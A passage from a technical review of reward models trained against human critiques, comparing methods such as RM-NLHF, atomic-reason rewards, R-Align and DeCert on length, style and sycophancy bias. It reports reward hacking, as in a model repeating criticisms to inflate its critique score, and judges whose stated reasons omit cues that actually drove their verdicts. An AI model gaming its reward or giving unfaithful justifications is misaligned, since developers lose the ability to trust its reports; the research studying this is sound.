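Ye and colleagues tried a small number of human critiques early on and report slightly higher accuracy than with critiques from GPT-4, but they give no figures. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on many more human critiques, and one of their tests sets style against correctness. They used a public dataset of about 40,000 prompts, each with two responses and up to three human critiques per response. A language model turned each critique into principles with a yes or no answer, such as "accuracy of information: yes", and had to cite the passage in the critique that supported the answer. The researchers kept a principle only if all the annotators of that response had raised something similar. Three volunteers checked 126 examples, and the majority agreed with the extracted principle and answer 88.9% of the time.

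The reward model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, receives a prompt, a response and one principle, and learns to predict "Yes" or "No". Its score is log p(Yes) − log p(No), so a 90% probability of "Yes" gives a score of about 2.2. It needs no critique after training, but someone has to supply a principle. Wang and colleagues chose one to suit each category of RM-Bench. The table shows accuracy on that benchmark in per cent.

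| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels (Bradley-Terry) | 89.2 | 82.0 | 64.2 | 78.5 |
| One principle, "helpfulness" | 85.3 | 82.3 | 72.2 | 79.9 |
| Many principles | 85.5 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 83.6 |
| Many principles, tested only on accuracy | 85.3 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 81.9 |

Training on many principles raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16.3 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 3.7. This is a much better trade-off than length calibration achieved on the same benchmark, where the gain and loss almost cancelled out. The choice of principle at test time explains little of the gain, since using accuracy as the only principle still gave 79.6% on hard pairs.

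The "helpfulness" model is a partial control. It learned from yes/no labels based on the annotators' overall ratings, without their reasons, and still gained 8 points on hard pairs. About half of the improvement may therefore come from judging responses one at a time, or from using only cases where all three annotators agreed. The other half plausibly comes from the reasons. A long response may be comprehensive but unclear, so its length cannot predict the answers on both comprehensiveness and clarity, and the model has to use something else. Shuffling the principles between responses would test this explanation, but Wang and colleagues' ablations do not include that test.

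They also tested pairs in which all three annotators agreed that only one response repeated itself, a fault that often comes with padding. Accuracy rose from 89.7% with preference labels to 100% with principles. Judging by the percentages, the set probably had only about 39 pairs, so the gain is about four.

Wang and colleagues mention agreement with the user's beliefs as a known problem of reward models, but their main experiments do not test for it. Their training data may also contain little about it. The most common principles concern clarity, accuracy and relevance, and requiring all annotators to raise a similar point cut about 1.2 million extracted principles to 100,000. Flattery may well be a fault that only one annotator in three notices, and such faults would rarely survive this filter. A developer could still use the trained model to check whether a response avoids flattery, because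 it accepts any principle, but its accuracy on clarity or repetition does not show how well it would judge flattery.

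## Generative reward models graded against human critiques

A generative reward model writes a critique before its verdict, so a developer can grade both. Two experiments from early 2026 did this by checking whether the model's critique made the same points as critiques by human annotators. Both took the human critiques from HelpSteer3, a public NVIDIA dataset.

### The critiques in HelpSteer3

For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions compared pairs of chatbot responses. The published set has 40,476 pairs. Just under half answer general questions, and the rest concern science, programming or languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. Annotators of science questions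 needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the internet but not use language models.

The responses average about 1,700 characters, so 50 words can cover only the main differences between them. For each pair, the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This filtering removes careless work, but it can also discard the rating of the one annotator who noticed a fault the others missed. It also explains part of the very high agreement they report (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect).

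A reward model trained on the labels alone can learn to favour length, depending on which part of the dataset it is trained on. The researchers trained two scalar reward models from the same language model, one on the English pairs and one on the multilingual pairs. On RM-Bench, the English model picked the better response 84.6% of the time when both responses were concise, but 59.8% of the time when the worse one was verbose. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two parts of the dataset differ in their annotators, languages and typical response lengths, any of which might be the cause.

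Some of the preference for style comes from the annotation instructions, which told annotators of code to consider whether a response had enough comments and followed established coding style. A reward model trained only on their labels scored 94.0% on RM-Bench's easy pairs but only 52.2% on the hard ones, where style favours the worse response. A reward model graded against critiques that praise well-commented code would learn the same preference.

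Writing critiques did not solve the problem by itself. A generative reward model trained on the English pairs, with no check on its critiques, got 72.1% of the hard pairs right, compared with 71.1% for the scalar model. The comparison is rough because the two started from different language models.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

A model that guesses which of two responses is better will be right half the time, whereas a model rarely reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem through invalid working, because there are many possible answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that outcome-only training on comparisons therefore reinforces many bad critiques that happen to end in the right verdict.

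One example compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The human critic preferred A because it was accurate, while B contained historical inaccuracies. A reward model also chose A, but wrote that both responses were factually correct and that A's "comprehensive approach" made it better. Outcome-only training would give this critique full reward, although the same reasoning could favour a long, inaccurate answer over a short, accurate one.

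The researchers measured how common this is by comparing several models' critiques with the human ones on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on verdicts alone. These models are no longer among the strongest, and newer ones may do better.

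"Flawed" here means that, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the critique shared too few of its main arguments with the human critique. A critique that gave a valid reason the annotators had not mentioned could therefore count as flawed, which may inflate the percentages.

The researchers tested this way of grading on 49 critiques that they had marked as correct or incorrect by hand. With the human critique for comparison, Gemini agreed with them on 45, and GPT-5 mini, the cheaper model they used in training, agreed on 42. Without it, Gemini agreed on only 36 and GPT-5 mini on 24. The sample is small, but it suggests that human critiques make a model's reasons much easier to grade.

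### Rewarding the same arguments

In RM-NLHF, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, GPT-5 mini extracts the key arguments from the human critique and from the model's. A key argument is one strong enough to justify the verdict by itself. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same response. Precision P is the share of the model's arguments that match a human one, and recall R is the share of the human arguments that the model found. The similarity of the two critiques is their F1 score:

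F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The model's reward depends on both the verdict and this score:

- a wrong verdict earns 0
- a right verdict with an F1 of 0.5 or less earns 1
- a right verdict with an F1 above 0.5 earns 1 + λ, where λ is a bonus of at most 1

Output in an invalid format earns −1.

In the French Revolution example, the only human argument is that B is inaccurate. The critique that praised A's comprehensive approach doesn't match this argument, so it earns 1. A critique that mentions only the inaccuracies has an F1 of 1 and earns the bonus. If it also says that A is better organised, precision falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67, but it still earns the bonus. With a second unmatched argument, F1 is exactly 0.5 and the bonus is lost. The reward therefore falls between the weak and strong readings of a reason described at the start, because the model can add one reason that the annotator did not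 give, such as length, without losing the bonus, but not two.

The bonus also lets the model learn from pairs it already judges correctly. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several critiques for each pair (eight in this experiment) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight reach the right verdict but only two make the annotator's point, all eight score 1 under outcome-only training, so the model learns nothing from the pair. With a bonus of 0.5, the average is 1.125, so training makes those two critiques more likely and the other six less likely.

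The model learned to exploit this grading. When rewarded for recall instead of F1, it wrote too many criticisms, because each one might match a human criticism. Even with F1, long training runs led it to repeat identical criticisms, and its critique reward kept rising while its verdicts got worse. GPT-5 mini now checks for repetition first and gives any critique that repeats itself an F1 of zero. A model can therefore learn shortcuts even when its reasons are graded instead of its verdicts.

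### Where human critiques are missing

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs came with human critiques. In a preliminary experiment, giving the bonus on those pairs and plain verdict rewards on the rest did worse than outcome-only training on all the pairs. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the two reward schemes.

They instead trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward. It takes the question, both responses and the generated critique, and outputs a single number. If it outputs 1.3 for a critique with the right verdict, the critique gets a bonus of 0.3. They trained MetaRM on the pairs that have human critiques. They updated it at every step because the critiques it grades change as training goes on. A version they trained once and left unchanged gradually became less accurate.

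MetaRM is itself a reward model, so it can learn shortcuts. It has no human critiques for the pairs it grades, and it may learn only what a well-rewarded critique usually looks like. Compared with outcome-only training, critiques from RM-NLHF used "unusable", "critical" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive", "clear" and "detailed" less often. This shift could mean that the model had stopped rewarding length, or only that it had learned to sound critical.

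### The size of the gain

The paper reports an average accuracy of 0.6481 over seven benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter version of RM-NLHF, but the seven scores it lists average 0.634. For the reported average to be right, the scores would have to be too low by almost 10 percentage points in total, and they are the same in both tables that list them. The same model trained without any critique reward averages 0.616, so the gain is about 1.9 points, not the 3.2 implied by the reported average. Accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points.

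The error also affects the conclusions about which parts of the method matter.

| Training | Average in the paper (%) | Mean of the seven scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| Bonus paid for wrong verdicts too | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| MetaRM also trained on pairs without critiques | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| No critique reward | 61.6 | 61.6 |

Wang and colleagues describe the loss from giving the bonus for wrong verdicts as substantial, but on the corrected figures it is 0.6 points. They also conclude that MetaRM works better when it learns only from HelpSteer3's critiques. That difference shrinks to 0.1 points on the corrected figures, which is too small to support the conclusion.

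None of the seven benchmarks separates style from correctness the way RM-Bench does. The researchers left out older benchmarks, including RM-Bench, in case the base models had seen them during training. They cite evidence that even spurious rewards sometimes improve the scores of Qwen2.5 models. The precaution was reasonable, but the same evidence is a good reason to include a control with irrelevant critiques, and they did not include one.

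### Lists of separate reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use stricter grading in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They first had GPT-5 split the human critiques into atomic reasons, short statements that each make one specific point. They told it to keep only concrete faults that the responses support, and to discard vague, subjective or contradictory remarks. For example, it discards "Response 2 is better" but keeps a complaint that a response includes irrelevant information.

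The reward model must also list its reasons, most important first, before it gives its verdict. Another language model then matches these reasons to the human ones. Each reason can be matched only once, so one broad statement cannot count as several human reasons.

One of their examples is a request for advertisements for a game called Tips. The user wants the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress and sets a limit of 100. The annotators preferred response B and gave four reasons:

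- A leaves out the name "Tips".
- A uses hashtags, which do not suit an advertisement.
- A exceeds 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The reasons shown for o3-mini are that B includes the label "Under 100 Characters", has appealing emoji and separates its options clearly. None of these matches a human reason, and o3-mini did not check whether the label was accurate. The reasons shown for o3 are that A breaks the limit, that A never names the game, and that B omits the idea of playing in advance but follows the other instructions better. These match three of the four human reasons.

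The reward is the *average precision* of the list, multiplied by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong. To calculate average precision, go down the model's list and stop at each reason that matches a human one. At each stop, work out what share of the reasons so far have matched. Then add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. If o3's list contained only its three matching reasons, it would score

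(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3) / 4 = 0.75

The o3-mini list scores 0, the same as a wrong verdict. Under RM-NLHF it would still have earned 1 for choosing B.

The order of the reasons matters. If o3 had begun with two remarks about style, its matches would have been in third, fourth and fifth place, for a score of

(1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36

If the same two remarks came at the end, the score would stay at 0.75. Adding a reason at the end can raise the score but never lower it. If a sixth reason mentioned the hashtags, the score would rise to 0.92. The researchers did not limit the number of reasons during training, so this reward favours long lists, like the recall reward that failed in RM-NLHF. The model learns to put the annotators' reasons first, but not to leave out reasons they did not give.

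Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for its reasons. It then gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons, so learning to write the annotators' reasons did not make it base its verdict on them. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the verdict's correctness fixes the contradiction, but a model could still choose the right response because of its length and then list good reasons.

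### How reasons decay without supervision

The researchers also used the matching to measure *rationale consistency*, the average share of human reasons that a model finds when it may list only five. In the advertising example, o3 found three of the four human reasons, a score of 0.75. Across 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, the best of 19 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored only about 0.4. The ranking changed little when a different language model did the matching.

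They then trained two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, once with verdict rewards only and once with the combined reward. The table shows rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 and on 207 pairs of creative writing that a separate group of annotators had judged.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdicts only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdicts and critiques | 0.372 | 0.253 |

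Outcome-only training made the reasons worse, but the verdicts improved about as quickly as they did with the combined reward, so a developer who tracked only verdicts would not have noticed. Critiques raised consistency far above its starting level on HelpSteer3, but on creative writing, a new domain, they raised it by only 0.014. There, they mostly prevented the decline and made the model hardly any better at finding people's reasons. The HelpSteer3 result may also be inflated, because the researchers describe turning all of the dataset's critiques into training lists and do not mention setting aside the 1,000 test pairs.

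To see what had replaced the lost reasons, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 label common flaws. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one response without comparing it to the other. This rose to 62% with outcome-only training and fell to 0.05% with critiques. Reasons about only format, length or tone also became much more common with outcome-only training. With critiques, they were about as common as before training.

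The grading explains some of these changes. GPT-5 kept only faults from the human critiques, so praise rarely matches anything and the model learns to list faults. In one example, two responses describe the moves of a video-game character, and the annotators noted that B lacks a section called "Unique Abilities". The untrained model got credit for writing that A has this section, but the outcome-only model got none for writing that A includes all the required sections. These observations are nearly the same, so part of the measured decay may be a change in phrasing.

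Another example is harder to explain that way. The prompt asked how to stop a Python conversion tool from adding certain imports, and response A recommended an option that does not do this. The untrained and outcome-only models both praised A for giving the correct option, while the model trained with critiques identified the mistake. The researchers chose these examples, so the examples do not show how often either pattern occurs.

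Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that hides its real aims during training, and these experiments give no evidence that the reward models did this. The models had learned an ordinary shortcut, an easier way to get the right verdict.

### Accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench

The combined reward also improved the verdicts. The table gives percentage accuracy on RM-Bench, its Chat section, and JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct from incorrect answers to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

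| Model and training | RM-Bench Chat | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, verdicts only | 72.3 | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| 14 billion, verdicts and critiques | 75.7 | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| 30 billion, verdicts only | 68.7 | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| 30 billion, verdicts and critiques | 74.9 | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Chat is the part most relevant to length and style. Its worse responses are copies of good ones with an error inserted, sometimes by changing a single word, and both versions appear in plain and elaborate styles. The model could have gained its 3.4 or 6.2 points by spotting more errors or by paying less attention to style. Separate accuracy figures for easy and hard pairs would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only overall scores and scores by subject area. The larger gains on JudgeBench suggest that at least some of the improvement came from checking facts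 and logic.

The choice of labels can matter more than the critiques. NVIDIA's scalar reward model scored 75.4% on Chat after training on English labels and 86.2% after training on multilingual ones, a difference of almost 11 points without any supervision of reasons. These models were larger than the Qwen3 models and had a different base, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the table.

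Another group, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), found little benefit from either method when they re-ran both on two smaller models in *EnGRICH*, while testing a method of their own. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks and the RM-Bench score, both in per cent.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, average | Qwen3-4B, RM-Bench | Gemma 3 12B, average | Gemma 3 12B, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
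| Verdicts only | 65.9 | 73.8 | 67.4 | 72.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 74.0 | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| Atomic reasons | 65.9 | 73.6 | 66.6 | 71.2 |

The comparison is not entirely fair to the atomic-reason method, which can use only pairs with human critiques and so had 12,000 pairs, while the other two methods had 60,000. Coming close to outcome-only training with a fifth of the data is a reasonable result. RM-NLHF had all 60,000 pairs, but its gain of 1.9 points shrank to 0.3 on one model and became a small loss on the other. Although Li and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, and trained small add-on sets of weights with the main model frozen, the original gains may depend on the base model or on details of the training.

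### Evidence on length, style and sycophancy

Neither original paper tests its reward model on counterfactual pairs, in the main text or the appendices, so the evidence on how strongly the models favour length, style or flattery is indirect.

The best evidence is for length. RM-NLHF trained one policy with its reward model and another with the outcome-only version, for 100 steps each. The first policy wrote shorter responses, and four language-model judges still preferred them on average. We would expect this if the critiques had reduced the reward model's reliance on length. But a reward model that penalised errors and irrelevant material more heavily might also shorten responses, because long responses contain more of both. The experiment compared only two policies, and it does not show whether either reward model gave length the same weight as people do.

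The atomic reasons may discourage length more than the original critiques did. GPT-5 kept faults and discarded praise, so "overly verbose" stays in, while "A is more detailed" is dropped. This removes many of the vague compliments that a model could predict from length. But complaints about missing content also remain, and longer responses tend to leave out less. The researchers did not count how many reasons of each kind remained.

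For style, the results suggest that critiques undid the harm from outcome-only training without improving on the original model. The reward gives little incentive to go further because it does not penalise remarks about style at the end of a list, and some of the human reasons are about style, such as the hashtags in the advertisement or the inconsistent lists in the video-game example.

Neither paper tests for sycophancy, but one of the atomic reasons is relevant to it. A user insists that a British politician admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Response 1 suggests that the user means another politician, who may have called himself "mesmerized". One fault listed for this response is that it does not directly refute the user's claim. Reasons like this could teach a reward model to value correcting the user. But none of the three annotators makes this point in the comments the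 paper prints, so GPT-5 may have added it, against its instructions. The complaint also looks doubtful, because the response explains that the remark was a metaphor.

Neither experiment includes a random-explanation control. The usual control, which shuffles critiques between pairs, would not work well here because the model's reasons would hardly ever match the shuffled critiques. RM-NLHF would be almost the same as outcome-only training, and a model trained on the atomic-reason reward would learn almost nothing because that reward would nearly always be zero. A better control would give the same number of bonuses to critiques that name any concrete fault, whether or not an annotator mentioned it. If this worked as well as the real critiques, the benefit would come from rewarding the model for naming concrete faults, not from the annotators' particular reasons.

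Both rewards also leave annotators' biases in place, because they give nothing for a verdict that contradicts the label. Suppose the annotators preferred a flattering answer and explained that it was clearer. A reward model that criticises the flattery and picks the other answer gets 0 under either method. Under RM-NLHF, a model that picks the flattering answer gets 1, and can also get the bonus by repeating that the answer is clearer. The atomic-reason method would probably discard such a vague explanation, but it could still reward only a verdict that matches the label. Because people seldom name flattery or length as their reason, grading a model against their critiques could teach it their rationalisations along with their preferences.

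## Whether better reasons make a better reward model

A reward model whose critiques resemble people's is more useful only if it also trains a better policy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, tested this directly. It started with two models that score about equally well on ordinary tests: RRM-32B, a reward model trained to reason before it judges, and Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model less than half its size. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B agreed with the human preference in 74.7% of pairs and Qwen3-14B in 74.1%. Their scores were also within a point of each other on the benchmarks RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference.

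Lai and colleagues then trained a policy from Qwen3-8B with each model as the reward model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, code and conversation. The average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

### Right verdicts that fail the check

To explain the difference, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's critiques with reference critiques. Gemini picks out the decisive differences in the reference and checks whether the model's critique names them. A remark such as "A is more detailed" fails if the reference cites a specific error. *Spurious correctness* is the share of right verdicts whose critiques fail this check. The *fidelity score* is the share of all pairs in which the verdict is right and the critique passes:

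fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Their fidelity scores were therefore 30.6% and 44.5%, a gap of 14 points between models with almost the same accuracy.

The paper illustrates the danger with the example of a user whose presentation went badly. Response A is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and response B is clinical. A reward model that scores A higher because of its bullet points ranks this pair correctly, but a policy trained on it may learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

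R-Align, the method that Lai and colleagues propose, gives the model a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and its critique passes the check, and 0 otherwise. In the earlier French Revolution example, the critique that praised A for being comprehensive would still receive 1 under RM-NLHF, the method of Wang and colleagues, but it receives 0 under R-Align, the same as a wrong verdict. Extra reasons do not lower the R-Align reward if they are true and the critique also names the decisive ones.

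The table shows the results on HelpSteer3, in per cent.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, none | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 |

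R-Align made the critiques much better by this measure but improved accuracy by less than a point over outcome-only training. Outcome-only training made the larger model's critiques worse, as Wang and colleagues had found with atomic reasons, but made little difference to the smaller model's.

### The reference critiques

Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference critiques. For HelpSteer3, it merged three annotators' comments into one critique, giving objective errors priority over matters of taste. Most of the other training and test data had labels but no comments, so Gemini received the label and explained why the preferred response was better. R-Align therefore largely tests a language model's explanations for preference labels, and only partly human critiques.

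Explaining a given label can hide annotator-side bias. The instructions told Gemini never to question the label, and to fall back on tone, brevity or formatting if it found no substantial difference. When Gemini judged the PPE-Preference pairs without seeing the labels, it agreed with only 62.7% of them, so more than a third of its explanations defended a choice it would not have made itself. If annotators had chosen some of those responses for their length or flattery, the reference explanation would still give a respectable reason.

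Gemini 3 Pro also has the lowest spurious correctness of the models tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%, which is unsurprising because its critiques were compared with its own. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored between 3% and 13% when they reasoned at length first. Lai and colleagues take this convergence as a sign that the decisive reasons are fairly objective, although strong language models may also share some tastes. People repeated the comparison for 53 of Qwen3-14B's critiques and mostly agreed with Gemini (an F1 score of 0.90). Because they were checking whether the critiques matched the references, their agreement does not show that the references gave the annotators' real reasons.

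### The policies

The next table gives average test scores for the policies. It separates WildBench and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges the overall quality of open-ended answers, from the other six tests. A language model also judges the answers in one of those six, MultiChallenge, but it checks each answer against a specific requirement.

| Reward model | All eight tests | WildBench and Arena-Hard | Other six |
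|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 53.9 | 49.7 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, no training | 58.1 | 63.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts only | 57.6 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 74.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, no training | 59.1 | 67.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts only | 59.4 | 72.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 76.4 | 56.8 |

R-Align beat outcome-only training by 2.1 and 2.3 points overall at the two model sizes. The large gains were on WildBench and Arena-Hard, whose language-model judges may share some of the reward model's preferences, including those for style. On the other six tests, R-Align gained 0.9 and 1.7 points, and the smaller R-Align model trained a worse policy than the same model with no reward training. The policy's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 32.0 to 26.9 with the smaller R-Align model but rose to 35.0 with the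 untrained one.

Across reward models, the policy's average score correlated at 0.95 with fidelity on HelpSteer3 and at 0.37 with accuracy. These figures appear to come from only seven reward models, the six in the table and RRM-32B. The paper does not list an average for RRM-32B's policy, but a value of about 54.8 reproduces both correlations. Without RRM-32B, the correlations are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, so most of the gap comes from that one model, which had good accuracy but poor critiques and a poor policy.

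Without RRM-32B, fidelity is still the better predictor on the other two benchmarks (0.81 against 0.66 on RewardBench 2, and 0.92 against 0.65 on PPE-Preference). The remaining six models come from one family, though, and R-Align had trained two of them for fidelity. The result is a good reason to measure critiques as well as verdicts, but the sample is too narrow to show that fidelity predicts policy quality in general.

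The runs also cannot show whether R-Align reduced the preference for length. The policy received a reward of +1 when the reward model preferred its response to a reference response written by another language model, and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 whenever its response was longer than the reference by more than a set limit, which fell gradually from 60% for short references to 40% for long ones. This rule applied under every reward model, so it would have stopped a policy from exploiting a strong preference for length. Lai and colleagues do not report response lengths and did not test for sycophancy.

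### Good critiques without references

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, independently tested the smaller R-Align model. It scored 72.8% on RM-Bench and 48.6% on JudgeBench, while a Qwen3-8B model they had trained on verdicts alone scored 73.5% and 48.3%. The two models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of R-Align's reward, but it suggests that R-Align's better critiques need not lead to better verdicts on new tests.

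Their method, DeCert, grades critiques without a reference. Language models check whether the responses support a critique's claims, whether the critique covers the most important differences, and whether its verdict follows from its claims. When several critiques of the same pair reach the right verdict, DeCert trains the model to prefer the best to the worst. Compared with outcome-only training on the same source data, DeCert raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2% on RM-Bench and from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench.

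DeCert also brought the model's reasons closer to those of HelpSteer3's annotators. The average precision of the model's reasons rose from 0.206 to 0.262, although it never saw the annotators' reasons in training. DeCert resembles the control suggested earlier for RM-NLHF, which would reward any concrete fault whether or not an annotator had mentioned it. Some of the benefit of grading critiques therefore seems to come from asking for specific, well-supported claims, which doesn't require human critiques.

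### Cues that judges leave out

A critique can match the annotators' reasons without influencing the verdict. Researchers test for this by adding an irrelevant cue to the input, then checking whether the verdict changes and whether the stated reasons mention the cue.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. In one test, the prompt labelled one text as from 2025 and the other as from 1950. GPT-4o chose the first text 72% of the time when it was labelled as the newer one and 42% when it was labelled as the older one. Gemini chose it 58% and 42% of the time. Other labels described the author as an expert, an ordinary person or a language model. The models never mentioned any of the labels in their justifications, and instead praised qualities such as clarity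 and completeness.

A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges and found that some judges' justifications do mention the date. For factual answers, the date appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's justifications and 46% of Gemma 3 27B's. Swapping the dates still changed how often they chose the first answer by 32 and 37 points, so mentioning the cue did not stop them from following it. For stories, the date appeared in 5% and 0% of the same two judges' justifications, and their choices shifted by about 30 points. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on stories, and its justifications never mentioned the date.

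These judges are no longer current, and in both studies they gave the verdict before the justification, so the justification could not have influenced the verdict. Generative reward models write their critiques first, so a critique can influence the verdict but may not.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, test the length problem more directly. They gave five small judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) pairs of summaries with the same content, one of them padded with redundant text. When the judges gave only a verdict and a short explanation, padding shifted 4 to 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary. When the prompt also told them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the shift was 9 to 14%, and about half to two thirds of the explanations echoed the cue. In a third procedure, the judges wrote notes with quoted evidence, then had to score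 the summaries from those notes alone. This reduced the shift to between 0 and 2%.

In the printed prompts, only this third procedure puts the reasons before the verdict, so the order may matter as much as the quoted evidence. The judges also declared far more ties under it than when they gave only a verdict, which leaves less room for a shift. But they declared nearly as many ties when told to consider the four criteria, and the shift was largest in that version. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

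Tapwal and colleagues also report that false labels made judges rewrite their explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. Their figures for this look wrong, because unrelated texts should score about 0.5 on their scale, yet explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries differed by 0.75 or more.

### Reasoning before the answer

Models trained to reason at length usually describe the basis of their answers more faithfully than other models do. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found this, but also found that they sometimes justify answers with reasons that leave out a systematic bias. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1, solving 445 logic puzzles with hints, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If reward models behave similarly, they will seldom mention length, because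 length usually predicts the right answer in their training data.

Written reasoning that leaves out a cue may still have contributed to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. For example, a cue might draw attention to a real argument that then decides the answer. Evidence also suggests that models need their reasoning for some problems. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that when a model was stopped after each step of its reasoning, fewer than 4% of its correct answers were available after the first step.

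Preferring the longer response needs no such calculation, so a judge could form that preference before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes models that settle on an answer before they reason. The researchers could read that answer from the model's internal activations and change it by altering those activations. On the one reasoning model they tried, they could read the answer to some extent but mostly failed to change it.

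### How good critiques can accompany a shortcut

Suppose two reward models train on 100 pairs, and the better response is also the longer one in 90 of them. Model Q finds the most serious fault in either response and votes against that response. Model L votes for the longer response, then finds the most serious fault in the shorter one. Both earn the full R-Align reward on the 90 pairs, because they reach the right verdict and name the same fault, but only Q earns it on the other 10.

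Q's total is therefore 100 and L's is 90, the same as they would earn from outcome-only training, so grading the critiques puts no extra pressure on L to change how it reaches its verdict. If the longer response had been better in all 100 pairs, both models would have had perfect accuracy, perfect fidelity and no spurious correctness. On a new pair in which the longer response is wrong, L would still vote for it and find something to criticise in the shorter one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning in general, that genuine and fabricated derivations can earn the same reward.

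The example assumes that a model can learn to find faults without using them in its verdict. In practice, learning to find faults may also improve the verdict, just as Lampinen and colleagues' agents made better choices when they learned to predict explanations. A model that has just written that B contains a serious error is also likely to reject B. But a preference for length can still determine which faults the model looks for.

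Judges can contain better information than their verdicts reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the better-looking answer is worse. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the same judges' internal activations agreed 84.6% of the time, and still 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. They also edited the activations of 41 judges and found internal pathways through which length and position affect the verdict.

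They caution that reading information from a model does not prove the model used it. Still, a judge with both kinds of information could use one to write its critique and the other to choose a winner.

### Swapping the critiques

Counterfactual pairs can reveal a judge's shortcut, however good its critiques are. To test how the critiques affect the verdict, a researcher can pad response A without changing its content. The judge writes one critique when shown the original A and another when shown the padded A. It then gives a verdict for each of the four combinations of response and critique, with the critique already supplied. The table shows invented probabilities that the judge chooses A.

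| Version of A | Critique written for the original | Critique written for the padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 62% |
| Padded | 73% | 82% |

Padding raises the probability from 50% to 82% when the judge writes its own critique, and to 73% when the original critique is held fixed, so much of the effect does not depend on changes to the critique. If the probability had stayed at 50% with the critique fixed, length would be acting through the critique, perhaps by leading the judge to list what the shorter response omits. The verdict would then depend on the written reasons, but the shortcut would have produced those reasons. Testing only whether the reasons affect the verdict would not reveal this.

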